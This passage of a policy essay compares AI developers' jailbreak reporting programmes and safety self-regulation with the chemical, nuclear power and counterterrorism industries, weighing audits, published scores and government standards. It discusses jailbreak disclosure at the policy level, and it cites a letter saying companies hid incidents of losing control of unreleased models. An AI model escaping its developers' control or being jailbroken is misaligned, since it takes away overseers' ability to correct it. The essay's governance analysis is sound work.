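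Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its programme for CBRN weapons. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Gleave attributes its openness to the government's suspension of Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled reports well. If that is right, outside pressure did more to make Anthropic open up than the seriousness of the risk did, since the CBRN programme remains closed.

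Developers may have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could later help victims prove negligence. Gleave proposes an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the government at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a fixed period. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre.

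Under this plan, developers would fund the rewards and help write the grading criteria, so the clearing house would need protection from its funders. Gleave also suggests that, in the interim, developers that still grade reports themselves let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how many times it did so.

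### Evidence from three other industries

The US chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. The trade association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, much as AI developers do now, and assessed its own progress every year. No outsider had to check the results, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

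King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that companies had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

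Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members perform worse. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

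The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during those years. The association could have pointed to real progress, and only a comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably wasn't the reason. A fall in successful jailbreaks across the AI industry would be equally hard to interpret.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, and the data leave out other aims of the programme, such as preparing for emergencies. But *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study, also found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems, in which each company benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it makes its own.

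In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King reviews the wider research, effective programmes tend to be backed by pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and to have clear and impartial checks on members, often by third parties.

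Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. US operators run a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards and assesses plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute works alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. At the time of King and Lenox's study, the institute had twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Operators could keep most discussions among themselves, but they knew that a persistent offender might face the regulator.

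AI developers may find it hard to copy this arrangement because they compete intensely. Regulation had reduced competition between the nuclear operators, so a company lost little by helping another. Like the operators, though, AI developers are few in number, which makes it easier to notice who isn't doing their share.

The closest precedent for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that each company can recognise a file another has found and decide whether to remove it. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, members shared fingerprints of more than 800 versions of the attacker's video, faster than any legislature could have acted.

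The group later became an independent organisation with an advisory committee that includes people from governments and civil society. But the public can't look through the database for news reports or evidence of war crimes that a company has listed by mistake. Outside advisers can ask about such errors, though they can't overrule the companies. This experience is useful to the Frontier Model Forum, but it provides little evidence of whether advisers improve decisions.

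### Whether government should set the standards

On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and FAR.AI. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they ask Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to pass stricter laws.

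The letter argues that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own promises. It welcomes recent voluntary disclosures but notes that the companies decide how much to reveal. This fits the chemical industry's experience. The letter doesn't specify what thresholds the standards should use, so agencies would still have to settle the questions that have divided the Forum's members.

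AI developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration believes the exemption would protect the leading companies from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), whose politics differ from the administration's, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

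Critics often describe company-backed legislation as regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The charge is plausible when a bill suits large companies, but a company's support doesn't prove that a rule is bad. A developer may sincerely want its rivals to take the same precautions and also benefit if small competitors can't afford them. It makes more sense to judge the rule by its terms, such as whether it applies to a small company only when its model is dangerous.

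Government standards can also suffer from capture, because officials who hope for jobs in the industry may go easy on it. The White House's unpublished framework shows that a government can be as closed as any consortium. Still, Congress can demand documents from an agency, courts can review its decisions, and voters can replace the people in charge. Nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum has comparable power over its board.

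### Which safeguards the evidence favours

The evidence best supports outside audits, especially when someone can act on the results. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and the contrast between the chemical and nuclear programmes is consistent with this. Outside audits are also practical because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another. However, the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one statistical study and one favourable case, and the two industries differed in more than their auditors.

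An auditor chosen and paid by the company it inspects would be a weak safeguard. The Forum or a future standards body could instead assign auditors and let them report serious failures directly to a regulator, as the nuclear institute did. The auditors would need to see the original test results and secret jailbreaks but wouldn't have to publish either.

Good indirect evidence supports publishing scores. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law required thousands of plants to report their emissions in the same way. AI companies could publish the number of jailbreaks at each severity level, the scores on each axis, how long the jailbreaks took to fix and how many ratings researchers disputed. Companies would have to count in the same way, or the one that looked hardest for jailbreaks would appear the least safe.

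There is less evidence for independent seats on a board, and one or two outsiders among six companies would lose every vote. Advisers without a vote have even less power. But independent members could challenge the limit itself, which auditors can't do. In the example of the six companies, an auditor could confirm that a model scored 50 and that the limit was 50. Somebody without a model to sell would have to argue for 35 before the limit was set, and a published record of the vote would show who had opposed the lower limit.
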